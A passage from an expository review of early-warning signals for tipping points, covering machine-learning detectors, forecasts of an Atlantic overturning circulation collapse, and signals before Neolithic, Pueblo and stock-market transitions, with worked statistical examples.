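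The filter's removal of slow swings is a likely reason. For a series of 500 points, it fits the curve to about 100 neighbouring points at a time, so it follows and removes most swings that last much longer than that. Every series in the library, stable or not, had been filtered this way, so the network was never trained on a stable series that still had its slow swings, as an unfiltered one does.

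Bauch and Anand advise researchers to use the same filter for training, testing and application. The filters did not always match in the 2021 tests, where the training series were filtered with Lowess but the sediment and climate records with a Gaussian kernel. Researchers can follow the advice only for filters that people choose. Burrowing animals and diffusion in ice also smooth a record, and researchers cannot reproduce that smoothing exactly in the training library.

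The result can also depend on record length. Grohganz, Bury and colleagues (2026), in *An Earth system deep learning classifier for tipping point detection*, apply such classifiers to the Earth's past. The inferred type of bifurcation changed between the 500-point and 1,500-point versions for both the sudden warming about 56 million years ago and a later shift at the end of the Oligocene.

### Other libraries and other kinds of tipping

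A network can recognise only the kinds of transition in its training library, so several teams have built new libraries. In *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) trained a network to separate catastrophic from non-catastrophic transitions, which is the distinction a lake manager needs. They report that it reliably predicted real transitions, from rapid climate changes to collapses of ecological populations. In *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023) covered five bifurcations of systems that change in steps, such as from one heartbeat to the next. In *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems*, Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues (2023) used simulations, with and without a phase transition, of the Ising model, a grid of tiny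 magnets that influence their neighbours.

Rate-induced tipping is harder to predict because the old state can remain stable throughout. One approach trains a neural network on many simulated runs of simple systems, with drifting conditions and random disturbances, to estimate the probability that a run will tip. It gave warnings well in advance on three standard systems. Researchers usually remove the trend from the data, but Du Plessis and colleagues note an argument for keeping it here, because it shows how far the system lags behind changing conditions.

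Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping*, measure that lag indirectly. Their method describes a system as a combination of patterns that each grow, fade or oscillate at a fixed rate, then measures how badly this description predicts the next step. For rate-induced tipping, they add the changing outside condition to the description. Near the moving stable state, the lag approximately follows

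next lag = (fraction that recovery leaves) × lag + shift of the stable state

Suppose recovery leaves 80 per cent of the lag at each step. If the stable state shifts by 0.1 per step, the lag levels off at 0.5. At 0.2 per step it would level off at 1.0, so a system whose ridge is 0.8 away will tip. The recovery rate is the same in both cases, so in this simplified picture the classical signals cannot distinguish them.

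In a simulated oscillator, variance and autocorrelation rose both in the runs that tipped and in those that did not. The prediction error rose much more in the runs that tipped. A neural network that chose which quantities to follow separated the two groups better than a fixed list did, especially in systems with many variables. The team also reports warnings in real records, including one from before a 1996 power blackout in western North America. Those records all end in a transition, so they can't be used to test for false alarms.

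### Estimating the distance to the threshold

A class label does not show when a transition will occur, and Bury and colleagues state that their method cannot predict the exact timing. Some newer detectors therefore estimate a quantity instead of choosing a class. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, train a network to estimate the value of the outside condition at which the system will tip, using data on both the system's state and that condition. The network also accepts irregularly spaced measurements, so researchers need not interpolate. Du Plessis and colleagues point to further work on distance to the threshold, and to a detector by Boulton and Fadera (2026) that estimates the time left before the transition.

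Estimating the time left before a tipping point requires a forecast of what people will do, but estimating the distance to it does not. If a lake can take another 30 units of nutrients and the load rises by one unit a year, it has 30 years left. If the load rises half as fast, it has 60 years, although the distance is still 30 units. Noise can tip the system earlier than either estimate implies.

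A predicted distance to a threshold can also be meaningless, because a network trained only on systems with thresholds will return a distance even for a system that has none. Such a detector needs non-tipping examples and a way to report that it detects no threshold, just as a classifier does.

### Choosing the examples that do not tip

In Bury and colleagues' neutral class, only the noise changes. The network therefore learned to separate systems approaching a bifurcation from systems under constant conditions. The library has no class for a system whose conditions worsen and whose recovery slows without a bifurcation, such as the grazed population with K = 5 or the melting sea ice. Given a record from such a system, the network has to divide its probabilities among four classes, none of which is quite right, and the neutral class may fit worst because it contains no slowing. The controls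 in the yeast experiments also lacked a system of this kind.

A detector's false-positive rate is an average over the test cases that don't tip. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of systems that tip, but gives false alarms for 2 per cent of systems under constant conditions and 60 per cent of systems that decline smoothly without tipping. The table is based on these invented figures and a tipping rate of one system in 50.

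| Share of non-tipping systems that decline smoothly | False-positive rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 48% |
| 10% | 8% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |

A researcher who tested only against constant conditions would report the results in the first row. People mostly monitor systems they believe to be under stress, so the last row may better reflect actual use, although tipping should also be more common among such systems.

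Harder examples would help. In a simple model of the Atlantic's currents, Nathaniel and colleagues compared runs that crossed a fold with runs in which the inflow of fresh water stopped rising just short of it. For rate-induced tipping, the inflow followed the same pattern in both groups but at different speeds. Near misses like these keep a detector from succeeding just by picking up that conditions are changing. But they still come from a model that has a threshold, and a real system may not have one.

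Running more simulations of the same kind cannot show which stable cases the training library should include. Half a million simulated series give a precise error rate for the library, but how relevant that rate is to a particular lake depends on how closely the library resembles the lake. If a system has tipped and recovered many times, researchers can check the resemblance against its quiet periods. For a system that has never tipped, they have to rely on knowledge of its mechanisms, which the method was supposed to make less necessary. Du Plessis and colleagues call a representative set of non-tipping examples crucial for any detector in operational use, and report that current detectors remain prone to false positives outside their training data.

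They also describe a possible remedy, in-context learning, in which a network uses information supplied with a new problem to adapt to it without further training. Networks trained on bifurcations have handled rate-induced and noise-induced tipping reasonably well in this way. However, a detector extended to new kinds of tipping must also avoid false alarms for new kinds of stability.

### Reading an output of "probability 1"

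Du Plessis and colleagues report that some classifiers give a probability of 1 well before the transition, and they find it unclear what this means when future conditions can vary. In Bury and colleagues' library, the changing coefficient always continued to the bifurcation. An output of 1 for a fold therefore means at most that the series resembles those that reached a fold when conditions kept worsening. If people reverse the change in time, the system may not tip, and the output would not have been wrong.

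The network's probability also depends on how common each class was in training. Suppose the four classes were equally common, so three-quarters of the series were heading for a bifurcation, and the network gives those three classes a combined probability of 99 per cent. The record has then raised the odds of a bifurcation from 3:1 to 99:1, a factor of 33. For a real system with a 2 per cent chance of tipping before the record is considered, the same factor raises the odds from 1:49 to 33:49, or a probability of about 40 per cent. This correction still assumes that the network's probabilities are accurate within its training library and that the real system resembles the library.

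A high AUC does not guarantee that a detector's outputs are accurate probabilities, because AUC depends only on how the outputs are ranked. Halving every output, for example, would leave the AUC unchanged. With thousands of simulated series, researchers can check the probabilities separately by taking all the series with an output near 0.9 and counting whether about nine in ten of them tip. They cannot do this for a system that has never tipped, because it has no transitions to count.

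## The Atlantic overturning circulation, which has not tipped in modern records

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is the best-known system that has never tipped under observation. Its currents carry warm, salty water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. Instruments have measured it continuously only since 2004, but records of sea-surface temperature, which may reflect its strength, go back to the nineteenth century. Several teams have looked for early-warning signals in those records, and one has used them to estimate the year of collapse.

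### How salt could stop the currents

Water flowing north through the Atlantic cools until it is dense enough to sink, as *Connecting complex and simplified models of tipping elements* describes. Salt also makes the water denser, and the current brings much of that salt north. If rain or melting ice dilutes the northern water, less of it sinks. The current then weakens and brings less salt, which makes the northern water fresher still.

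The oceanographer Henry Stommel put this feedback into equations in 1961. In a simplified version, S is how much fresher the northern water is than the southern, in units where S = 1 would cancel the effect of the north's colder temperature. F is the supply of fresh water to the north, and q is the strength of the current:

q = 1 − S

dS/dt = F − qS

The term qS is the rate at which the current evens out the difference in salt. When S is steady, F = S(1 − S), which cannot exceed 0.25.

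| Fresh water, F | Salt difference, S | Current, q | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The current weakens by half as F rises to the fold at 0.25. With any more fresh water, the north keeps getting fresher until the circulation collapses.

Whether the real Atlantic has this fold depends on how strong the salt feedback is and what opposes it. Rietkerk and colleagues simulated both possibilities with another simple model. A growing supply of fresh water led to a tipping point when the feedback was strong, but salinity changed smoothly and reversibly when it was weak. Autocorrelation, variance and an estimate of the recovery rate all gave significant warnings in both cases.

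Tipping is common in simple models of the AMOC but rarer in complex ones. Rietkerk and colleagues suggest that the complex models may contain stabilising processes that the simple ones leave out, but that they could also be too stable. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) reported the first tipping event in one widely used climate model, caused by adding fresh water. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, models of every level of complexity can now produce an abrupt collapse under idealised additions of fresh water. But the AMOC does not collapse abruptly this century in any of the latest generation of climate models (CMIP6). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has less confidence in that finding than it once did.

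### Sea temperatures as a stand-in for the flow

One patch of the North Atlantic has cooled while almost everywhere else has warmed. Many researchers attribute this "warming hole" at least partly to a weaker AMOC that carries less heat there. The usual index of the AMOC is therefore the average surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a ring of currents in that region, minus the global average surface temperature.

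In *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2021), Boers analysed this index and others based on temperature and salinity. Variance and autocorrelation can rise simply because the weather that disturbs the ocean has changed, so he estimated the recovery rate more directly. He compared each change in the index with the index's value at the time. If the index loses 20 per cent of any deviation in a year, the slope of this relation is −0.2, and a slope closer to zero means slower recovery. He also allowed for changes over time in the autocorrelation of the disturbances. The slope rose significantly towards zero in both the temperature and salinity indices.

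Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues, including Boers, examined whether changes in data collection could have produced the signal in *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints* (2023). Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and datasets handle the gaps differently. HadSST leaves them empty, so its early averages come from fewer places and vary more. HadCRUT fills them by statistical estimation, which adds uncertainty. The salinity dataset fills them partly by carrying earlier values forward, which can look like critical slowing down.

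The team also replaced Boers's significance test with one that randomised the temperatures themselves. Boers's test had the same flaw as the one in his ice-core study. The team applied the new test to 20,000 versions of the HadSST index and 200 versions of the HadCRUT index, each consistent with the known measurement errors.

Slowing down was significant at the 5 per cent level in 86 per cent of the HadSST versions and 65 per cent of the HadCRUT versions. The result therefore holds under most plausible corrections to the data. These percentages are not the probability that the slowing down is real, because every version describes the same ocean over the same years. For salinity, the team imitated the gap-filling in its surrogates. This produced false trends, but in some regions of the Atlantic they were much smaller than the observed trends.

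Variance did worse than the recovery rate and autocorrelation. It had no overall trend because it fell markedly from 1850 to the 1950s, probably as the number of measurements grew. The evidence for slower recovery in North Atlantic surface temperatures is reasonably good, but it comes from the other two indicators, while the best-known forecast of a collapse relies heavily on variance.

### From a trend to a date

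Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used monthly temperatures from 1870 to 2020. They subtracted twice the global average, because the subpolar region should warm faster than the globe as a whole. The factor of two also gave the best match to a separate estimate of how much the AMOC weakened between 1957 and 2004.

They assumed that the resulting index x follows the equation for a fold, which in the letters used here is

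dx = (L − A(x − c)²) dt + s dW

L is the remaining distance to the threshold, c is the value of x at the threshold, A sets the time scale and s is the strength of the noise. They assumed that L was constant until some starting year and has fallen in a straight line since then. The recovery rate is k = 2√(AL) and the variance is V = s²/(2k), so

AL = (s²/4V)²

Every term on the right-hand side can be estimated from the data. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated the left-hand side in moving windows, found that 1924 was the best starting year, and drew a line through the later values. The line falls from 2.34 in 1924 to zero in 2057.

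This calculation is sensitive to the variance, because AL is proportional to 1/V² if the noise stays equally strong. The table uses only the starting year, 1924, and the centre of the last 50-year window, 71 years later in 1995. It shows how the date depends on the rise in variance between those two years.

| Rise in variance, 1924 to 1995 | Distance remaining in 1995 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
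| 60% | 39% | 2041 |
| 46% | 47% | 2058 |
| 30% | 59% | 2098 |
| 10% | 83% | 2333 |
| None | 100% | Never |

The fitted line corresponds to a rise of about 46 per cent. If a third of that rise came from changes in the data, the predicted date of collapse would move to the end of the century.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also fitted the whole equation at once by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that made the observed temperatures most probable. This gave an estimated tipping date of 2065. To find the uncertainty, they simulated 1,000 records from the fitted equation and re-estimated the date from each, which produced a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

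These are corrected figures. The preprint by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave an interval of 2034 to 2128, and the version that made headlines in July 2023 gave 2025 to 2095, as The Conversation reported at the time. The researchers later found two coding errors and disclosed them in 2024 with updated code (*CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*). The journal published an *Author Correction* in August 2025. The corrected result no longer includes a possible collapse within two years of publication.

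The interval covers only the uncertainty caused by noise, and it assumes that the fold, the straight-line approach and the temperature index are all correct. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that the real uncertainty is larger. When they checked the index by subtracting the global average once instead of twice, the estimate moved to 2123, which is after the end of the original interval. The new interval was 2075 to 2288.

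Their theory also leaves only a limited period for a useful warning. With 50-year windows, they could detect the rise in variance only once L had fallen from 2.7 to about 1.2, which happened in about 1998 on their fitted timeline. By the time L reaches 0.4, in about 2037 on the same timeline, the average wait for a chance collapse is shorter than the window.

### Other records and other dates

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the maximum-likelihood method on 10,000 simulated records from a system that cannot tip. The system's recovery rate was constant, but its average drifted and its disturbances became more strongly correlated over time. The method gave a collapse date for every record because it assumes that a threshold exists and fits one to whatever drift the record contains.

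A good fit to the record does little to show that an estimated tipping date is right. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that their equation matched the temperature record well. Ben-Yami and colleagues got a similarly good match with records from a two-variable version of Stommel's model, but the estimated dates were too early. That model has a fold, but it follows the fold equation only near the threshold.

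They then applied the method to other temperature datasets and other AMOC indices. With the index that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, the estimated collapse dates ranged from this millennium in their dataset, HadISST, to the 3000s in another, ERSST. With a different index, which subtracts South Atlantic from North Atlantic temperatures, the latest date was after 4700. For some indices, almost a quarter of the 200 versions of HadCRUT gave no collapse.

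HadISST was the only one of these datasets in which variance rose over the whole period, and part of that rise is artificial. Its gap-filling pulls estimates towards the average where measurements are scarce. This damps fluctuations in the early decades, so variance grows as coverage improves. By the simplified calculation above, even a modest artefact would make the forecast date decades earlier.

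The fitted recovery rate raises another doubt because it implies that a disturbance shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in about four months. In climate models, the AMOC's strongest fluctuations take between five and 100 years. Four months looks more like the time the sea surface takes to exchange heat with the air than the time an ocean-wide circulation takes to recover.

The difference also affects how much data a warning requires. By Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula for variance, detecting a halving of the recovery rate takes two windows of about 37 years each if disturbances fade in four months, or about 560 years each if they fade in five years. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) found signals up to 250 years before a simulated collapse in a complex climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

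The date also depends on future emissions. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen note that the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, which drives warming, has risen almost linearly. Ben-Yami and colleagues reply that this would continue only under an extreme scenario with no climate policy and a fast-growing fossil-fuel economy. The pressure on the AMOC may not have risen linearly in the past either. Air pollution probably held back the AMOC's weakening in recent decades, and meltwater from Greenland has increased faster than linearly.

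Morr and eight co-authors (2026) replied directly to the forecast in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*. The case for that conclusion is strong, but it does not follow that the AMOC is safe or that its recovery has not slowed. Ben-Yami and colleagues stress that a trend in the recovery rate is much less sensitive to these problems than a predicted collapse date, because it requires no assumption about the future and does not presuppose a threshold.

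*Predicting tipping points* (2026) points out that, at realistic speeds of change, the slowing may become detectable only long after the system has passed the threshold. A system that has just passed the threshold may still recover if conditions reverse soon enough. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical runs can show the same warning even though only one of them then tips.

### Climate models as controls

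Researchers have no reference ocean equivalent to Paul Lake, and climate models are the nearest substitute. Boers and colleagues (2026), in *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation in historical CMIP6 simulations*, looked for critical slowing down in 27 models' simulations of the years since 1850. They calculated three indicators for the subpolar temperature index and for the strength of the current itself at two latitudes.

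No model showed slowing down in the temperature index, although the real index does. Most models showed none in the current either, though a few individual runs did, even under a strict test. Boers and colleagues conclude that the simulated AMOC is not losing stability. They also conclude that the observed signal probably reflects a change in the real AMOC, which could be a loss of stability. Their reason is that the models include many other influences on North Atlantic temperatures, such as weather, volcanic eruptions and air pollution, and none of these produced the signal.

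This is a better control than surrogate data because the simulated oceans warm and fluctuate for physical reasons. The comparison makes it less likely that the observed signal is a side effect of a process the models represent well. If the models were independent, a result of none out of 27 would still be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 10 per cent. Many climate models share components, so the true upper limit is higher.

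The inference has a larger gap, because a real loss of AMOC stability is only one possible reason that the models don't match the observations. The models may also simulate a physical process badly, such as the effect of clouds or pollution on this patch of sea. Or the mismatch could come from the subpolar gyre, which may have a tipping point separate from the AMOC's.

Measurement problems are a fourth possible cause of the signal. A climate model has a temperature for every place and month, while the real record has gaps, changes of instrument and statistical corrections. The 2023 analysis by Ben-Yami and colleagues makes it less likely that these problems explain the whole signal. A more direct test would delete simulated temperatures wherever the historical record has none, add realistic errors, fill the gaps as the real datasets do, and then look for critical slowing down. If the signal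 appeared in models whose circulation is stable, it could not be taken as evidence that the real circulation is losing stability.

The comparison also lacks a positive control. None of the simulated circulations was losing stability, so we cannot tell from the study how often the temperature index would detect such a loss. A few individual runs still showed signals in the current, which is another reason for caution because the record of the real ocean is also a single run.

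An invented example illustrates how much these gaps matter to the method Rietkerk and colleagues propose for combining a signal with a prior probability. Suppose that experts put the probability of an approaching tipping point at 10 per cent, and that the observed signal would appear in 80 per cent of such cases. If the models contain every other possible cause, and the signal appears in 5 per cent of cases without a tipping point, observing it multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the probability to 64 per cent. But if there is also a 25 per cent chance that something outside the models produces the signal anyway, it appears in about 29 per cent of cases without a tipping point. Observing it then multiplies the odds by only 2.8 and raises the probability to 24 per cent. The example shows that the inference depends more on what the models leave out than on how many models there are.

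### What 61 experts agreed on and disputed

In June 2026, 61 oceanographers, climate scientists and mathematicians met to discuss whether the AMOC can collapse, has collapsed or will collapse. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the climate warms. They also agreed that the record of direct measurements, which covers about 20 years, is too short to separate the effect of human-caused warming from natural fluctuations.

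The participants broadly considered early-warning signals "not yet fit for purpose in real-world application", partly because of the risk of false positives and because the signals provide limited information without a physical understanding of the system. This is a judgement about current methods, not a measured error rate, but the group included specialists in the theory behind the signals.

The participants disagreed about the quantities that the calculation above requires. The prior probability depends on whether the AMOC can tip under realistic warming, which they disputed, although they considered it plausible that the circulation has more than one stable state. The weight of the signal depends partly on whether the warming hole is a reliable index of the AMOC, which they also disputed. Winds, clouds and pollution affect temperatures in that region too, and the relation between the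 index and the AMOC may change over time.

The most contentious question is whether the AMOC has weakened since about 1850. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) suggests that it has not, while *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) concludes that it is nearing a threshold. This matters for the early-warning signals because the fold equation predicts a weaker current as well as slower recovery. In the simplified Stommel model, a current at full strength is far from the fold. If the AMOC has not weakened, the observed slowing of recovery could still be real, but the equation behind the forecast would probably be wrong.

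MacGilchrist and colleagues also point out that researchers usually make a simulated AMOC collapse by adding fresh water, sometimes more than Greenland could realistically supply. In a warming world, the more important cause may be warmer air, which prevents the ocean from losing heat and so keeps the northern water from sinking. A warning that works for one cause may not work for the other, just as the yeast populations gave a clear signal under dilution and a weak one when their sugar ran short.

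### Evidence that could come before a collapse

The forecast's predictions for the years before the collapse are hard to test. If the line that leads to 2057 is right, variance should grow by another 16 per cent between the 50-year window that ended around 2020 and the one that ends around 2036. Each variance estimate has a standard error of about 14 per cent, so 16 more years of temperatures could hardly confirm or refute the prediction.

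Records with different weaknesses would add more than further analysis of the same temperatures. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* uses bivalve shells, a record that does not depend on how many ships crossed the region. The shells show a recent destabilisation, which supports the view that something in the subpolar ocean has changed. But they also show one in the early twentieth century, and the AMOC did not collapse after it. The earlier signal was therefore either a false alarm for the AMOC or a sign of a smaller change, perhaps in the gyre, and the same could be true of the recent one.

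Signals based on the physics of the current may be more specific than variance and autocorrelation, which depended on the years analysed in van Westen and colleagues' simulated collapse. They propose monitoring how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic. This transport reached a minimum before the simulated collapse. They interpret reconstructions of the present ocean as suggesting that the AMOC is on its way to tipping. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) describe another candidate signal in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*. In their detailed ocean model, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward shift since 1993, but no such jump.

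Both proposals come from simulations that ended in a collapse, so they have the same weakness as studies that look only at lakes that tipped. Rietkerk and colleagues ask how often the freshwater signal would appear under similar conditions if the circulation did not tip, and the same question applies to the Gulf Stream signal. Researchers could answer it for complex models by including near misses, as Nathaniel and colleagues did for a simple model, and by repeating the experiment with warming as the cause.

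Such runs could also test the statistical signals. One group of researchers would simulate many Atlantics, some with a tipping point and some without, and add the gaps and errors of the real record to each simulation's data. A second group, not told which were which, would use the signals to forecast whether each would tip within, say, 50 years. If they could not tell the two kinds apart, the slowing in the real Atlantic should hardly change estimates of the danger. Accurate forecasts would justify more trust in the signals, but only to the extent that the simulated Atlantics resemble the real one.

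## Past societies and financial markets

Researchers have also looked for critical slowing down in societies and financial markets. Dakos and colleagues found 229 studies that applied early-warning signals to real data. Of these, 12 per cent came from the social sciences, and none of those reported an outright failure. But most of these social science studies start from a collapse that the researchers already know about, and they can rarely compare it with a similar, undisturbed case, as lake experiments do with a reference lake.

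### Neolithic populations

In *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016) studied the period from 8,000 to 4,000 years ago, when farming brought rapid population growth and then instability and collapse. No population counts exist from this period, so they used radiocarbon dates to estimate how population changed. Radioactive carbon in wood or bone decays at a known rate after death, so the amount left indicates the age. Because the amount in the atmosphere has varied, researchers correct each date with a calibration curve, which turns it into a spread of possible years. They then add up the spreads for a region, assuming that more people left more datable remains.

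Autocorrelation and variance both rose before the collapse in seven of nine regions. If each indicator had an independent 50% chance of rising in each region, both would rise in at least seven regions about once in 750 trials. If the two indicators always moved together, this would happen about once in 11 trials. Neighbouring regions also share a climate and a calibration curve, so the nine results are not independent.

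The dating method could produce a signal by itself. Spreading each date over many years smooths the record. Where the calibration curve is flat, the spread is wider and the autocorrelation is higher, so a flat stretch shortly before a collapse would look like slowing down. Calibration errors can also create artificial peaks and troughs in population estimates, as EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* notes. Downey and colleagues simulated the effects of calibration, sampling and the decay of old remains, and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the pattern.

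*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* also supports using radiocarbon dates to study long-term trends. It found that the summed dates correlate with the age structure of cemeteries, which reflects population growth. But early-warning signals depend on shorter fluctuations, which are harder to check. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin linked to evidence of the Neolithic decline* reports that forest grew back there between 2900 and 2500 BC, a sign of abandoned fields. The collapse in the warning-signal study happened more than a thousand years earlier, 6,225 years ago according to IFLScience. Its warnings appeared about 575 and 75 years beforehand, so even a correct alarm would have left the timing of the collapse very uncertain.

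### Building in Pueblo villages

Tree rings give much more precise dates. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) counted the trees that people in the south-western United States cut for building each year between about 500 and 1300. The region went through several building booms, each with its own architecture, pottery and pattern of settlement. The team examined five transformations, each at the end of a boom, and assumed that people's confidence in their way of life affected how much they built.

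They located the start of each decline by eye, left out the decline itself and removed the trend from the remaining data. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose before four of the five transformations. They compared the autocorrelation trends with those in 1,000 phase-randomised surrogates of each record and combined the results into a p-value of 0.0038. Bad years for maize occurred throughout the booms without ending them, which suggests that the condition of the society mattered as well as the weather.

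The team illustrated the idea with a model of public attitudes. The average attitude A runs from −1, when everyone is content, to 1, when everyone wants change. Each year it becomes

A(next year) = tanh(P + cA + noise)

Here P is the perceived seriousness of the society's problems, c is the pressure to agree with others, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Without noise, a small deviation shrinks each year to c(1 − A²) times its previous size. This factor is also the lag-1 autocorrelation. The table uses c = 1.5.

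| Seriousness of problems, P | Average attitude, A | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.86 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | −0.80 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | −0.65 | 0.87 |
| 0.208 (fold) | −0.58, then a jump to 0.92 | 1 |

Most people remain content almost until the jump, while the autocorrelation more than doubles. But if c is 0.9, there is no fold. As P rises from −0.5 to 0, the average attitude moves smoothly from −0.85 to 0, but the autocorrelation still rises from 0.24 to 0.9. The signal in the Pueblo records could therefore reflect a gradual loss of confidence without a tipping point.

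The rise in variance and autocorrelation could also come from having more dated trees to count. Suppose the true rate of building has a standard deviation of half its mean and a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next, and archaeologists find a random sample of the timbers. With four dated trees a year, real changes in building and sampling noise contribute equally to the variance, and the autocorrelation is 0.4. With 16 trees a year, real changes contribute four times as much as the noise, the autocorrelation is 0.64, and the total variance is ten times as large. Both indicators rise even though society recovers from disturbances as fast as before.

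Scheffer and colleagues analysed phases in which building was growing, so the number of dated timbers rose and the sampling noise changed with it. Removing the trend in the average does not remove this change in noise, and phase-randomised surrogates do not reproduce it. A fairer null model would simulate a stable society with the same growth in dated timbers. The Neolithic records could have the same problem, though the sampling simulations for those records address at least part of it.

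Every Pueblo record also ended in a transformation, which the team had identified from the building record itself. Leaving out the decline reduces the bias behind the prosecutor's fallacy, but there are still no comparable booms without a transformation from which to estimate how often false alarms occur.

The exception was the last transformation, in the late 1200s, when farmers left the region entirely. The indicators had no clear trend beforehand, and Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to outside causes, including drought. *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* provides separate evidence for this, describing famine, raids and a battle at Castle Rock Pueblo in which attackers killed at least 40 residents. However, the previous transformation, around 1217, also coincided with unusually poor conditions for maize, and the signals did rise before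 it. An outside shock therefore does not fully explain why they failed to rise before the last one. The last record was also so short that the team had to use 20-year windows, and it may not have been long enough to show a trend.

### Stock markets before a crash

Markets provide far more data, including long periods without a crash. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) analysed daily closing values of three American and two European stock indices in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*. In the Dow Jones, variance rose strongly before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, but autocorrelation had little or no trend. Results for the other indices were broadly similar.

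They then searched 115 years of Dow Jones data for periods in which Kendall's tau exceeded 0.9 for both variance and the strength of slow fluctuations. They found 16 such signals and counted nine as warnings of a major or minor crisis and seven as false alarms. Five of the false alarms came between 1945 and 1970. The count of nine depends on a generous deadline, since it includes a signal that ended in May 1927 as a warning of the crash in October 1929. If a crisis has to come within a year of the signal's start, only seven of the 16 signals are correct.

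The signal may still contain some information. It was present for about 22 of the 115 years, according to the dates Guttal and colleagues list, so a random day had roughly a one-in-five chance of falling within an alarm. Three of the four major crashes occurred during an alarm, and the fourth came ten days after one ended.

Part of this success may come from rising prices. Guttal and colleagues used closing values, and prices usually climb before a crash. A 1 per cent move is 20 points when an index stands at 2,000 and 40 points when it stands at 4,000, so if prices double and percentage moves stay the same size, the variance in points quadruples. When the team measured volatility, the variance of percentage changes, it did not rise consistently in the Dow Jones or the S&P 500 before the 2000 crash.

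In *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises*, Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) avoided this problem by using logarithms, which treat equal percentage changes alike. They tested six series from before four crises: the October 1987 crash, the 1997 Asian crisis, the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis. Their indicators were autocorrelation, standard deviation and mutual information, which also detects non-linear links between neighbouring values. For the null model, they randomly resampled the daily price changes and added them up to make artificial price histories.

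When Diks and colleagues analysed the 200 trading days before each crisis, autocorrelation rose significantly only before the 1987 crash (p = 0.045). When they used 500 days, it fell before the same crash. Across six series, three indicators and two record lengths, two of the 36 results had p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. The other was a rise in mutual information before 2008, which disappeared when they corrected for a change in the distribution of the data. No rise in standard deviation was significant at the 5 per cent level. Diks and colleagues note that their choice of crises, windows and smoothing differed from that of Guttal and colleagues, so the two studies do not strictly contradict each other on variance. Both teams concluded that autocorrelation gives no reliable warning.

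Guttal and colleagues attribute rising variance without slower recovery to stronger random shocks. Stronger noise increases the variance but not the autocorrelation, and it makes a jump more likely. In their model, doubling s², the square of the noise strength, from 0.5 to 1 cuts the average wait for a crash from about 12,000 time units to about 130, even though the recovery rate stays the same. Rising variance can therefore warn of noise-induced tipping if the noise is growing.

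This model still assumes that the market returns to a stable price level. Diks and colleagues point out that standard theories treat a share's underlying value as a random walk, which has no such level. After detrending, the autocorrelation of a random walk depends mainly on the smoothing curve. Variance would rise in turbulent times even though the market had no stable state to lose.

### How people break the conditions

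Unlike a lake turning murky, a market crash can be caused by expectations. If traders expect prices to fall next month, they sell today, and the crash can begin without a slow approach to a tipping point. Such a crash does not meet the first of the theory's four conditions, that a system passes slowly through a bifurcation at which a stable state loses its stability.

Outside shocks violate the second condition, that the noise is weak and simple. Droughts, wars and fuel shortages are large, last for months and often cause further shocks. Most past societies fail the third condition, enough good data, which is easier to meet in markets. When institutions intervene, they violate the fourth, that the outside condition keeps changing in a consistent direction. For example, a central bank can cut interest rates while a crisis is building, so the trend that a forecast extrapolates no longer holds.

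A published warning can violate the first or fourth condition, depending on how people react. Diks and colleagues, who describe traders as "atoms that can think", suggest that a warning could trigger or hasten the crisis it predicts. It could also prompt a rescue that prevents the crisis. Either reaction would change how accurate the detector appears.

Suppose 20 of 100 markets are heading for a crash. A detector identifies 16 of them and gives false alarms for 8 of the other 80. The table shows how its 24 alarms would look afterwards.

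| Effect of publishing the alarms | Crashes after an alarm | Alarms that appear right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 67% |
| Half of the predicted crashes do not happen | 8 | 33% |
| Half of the false alarms cause a crash | 20 | 83% |

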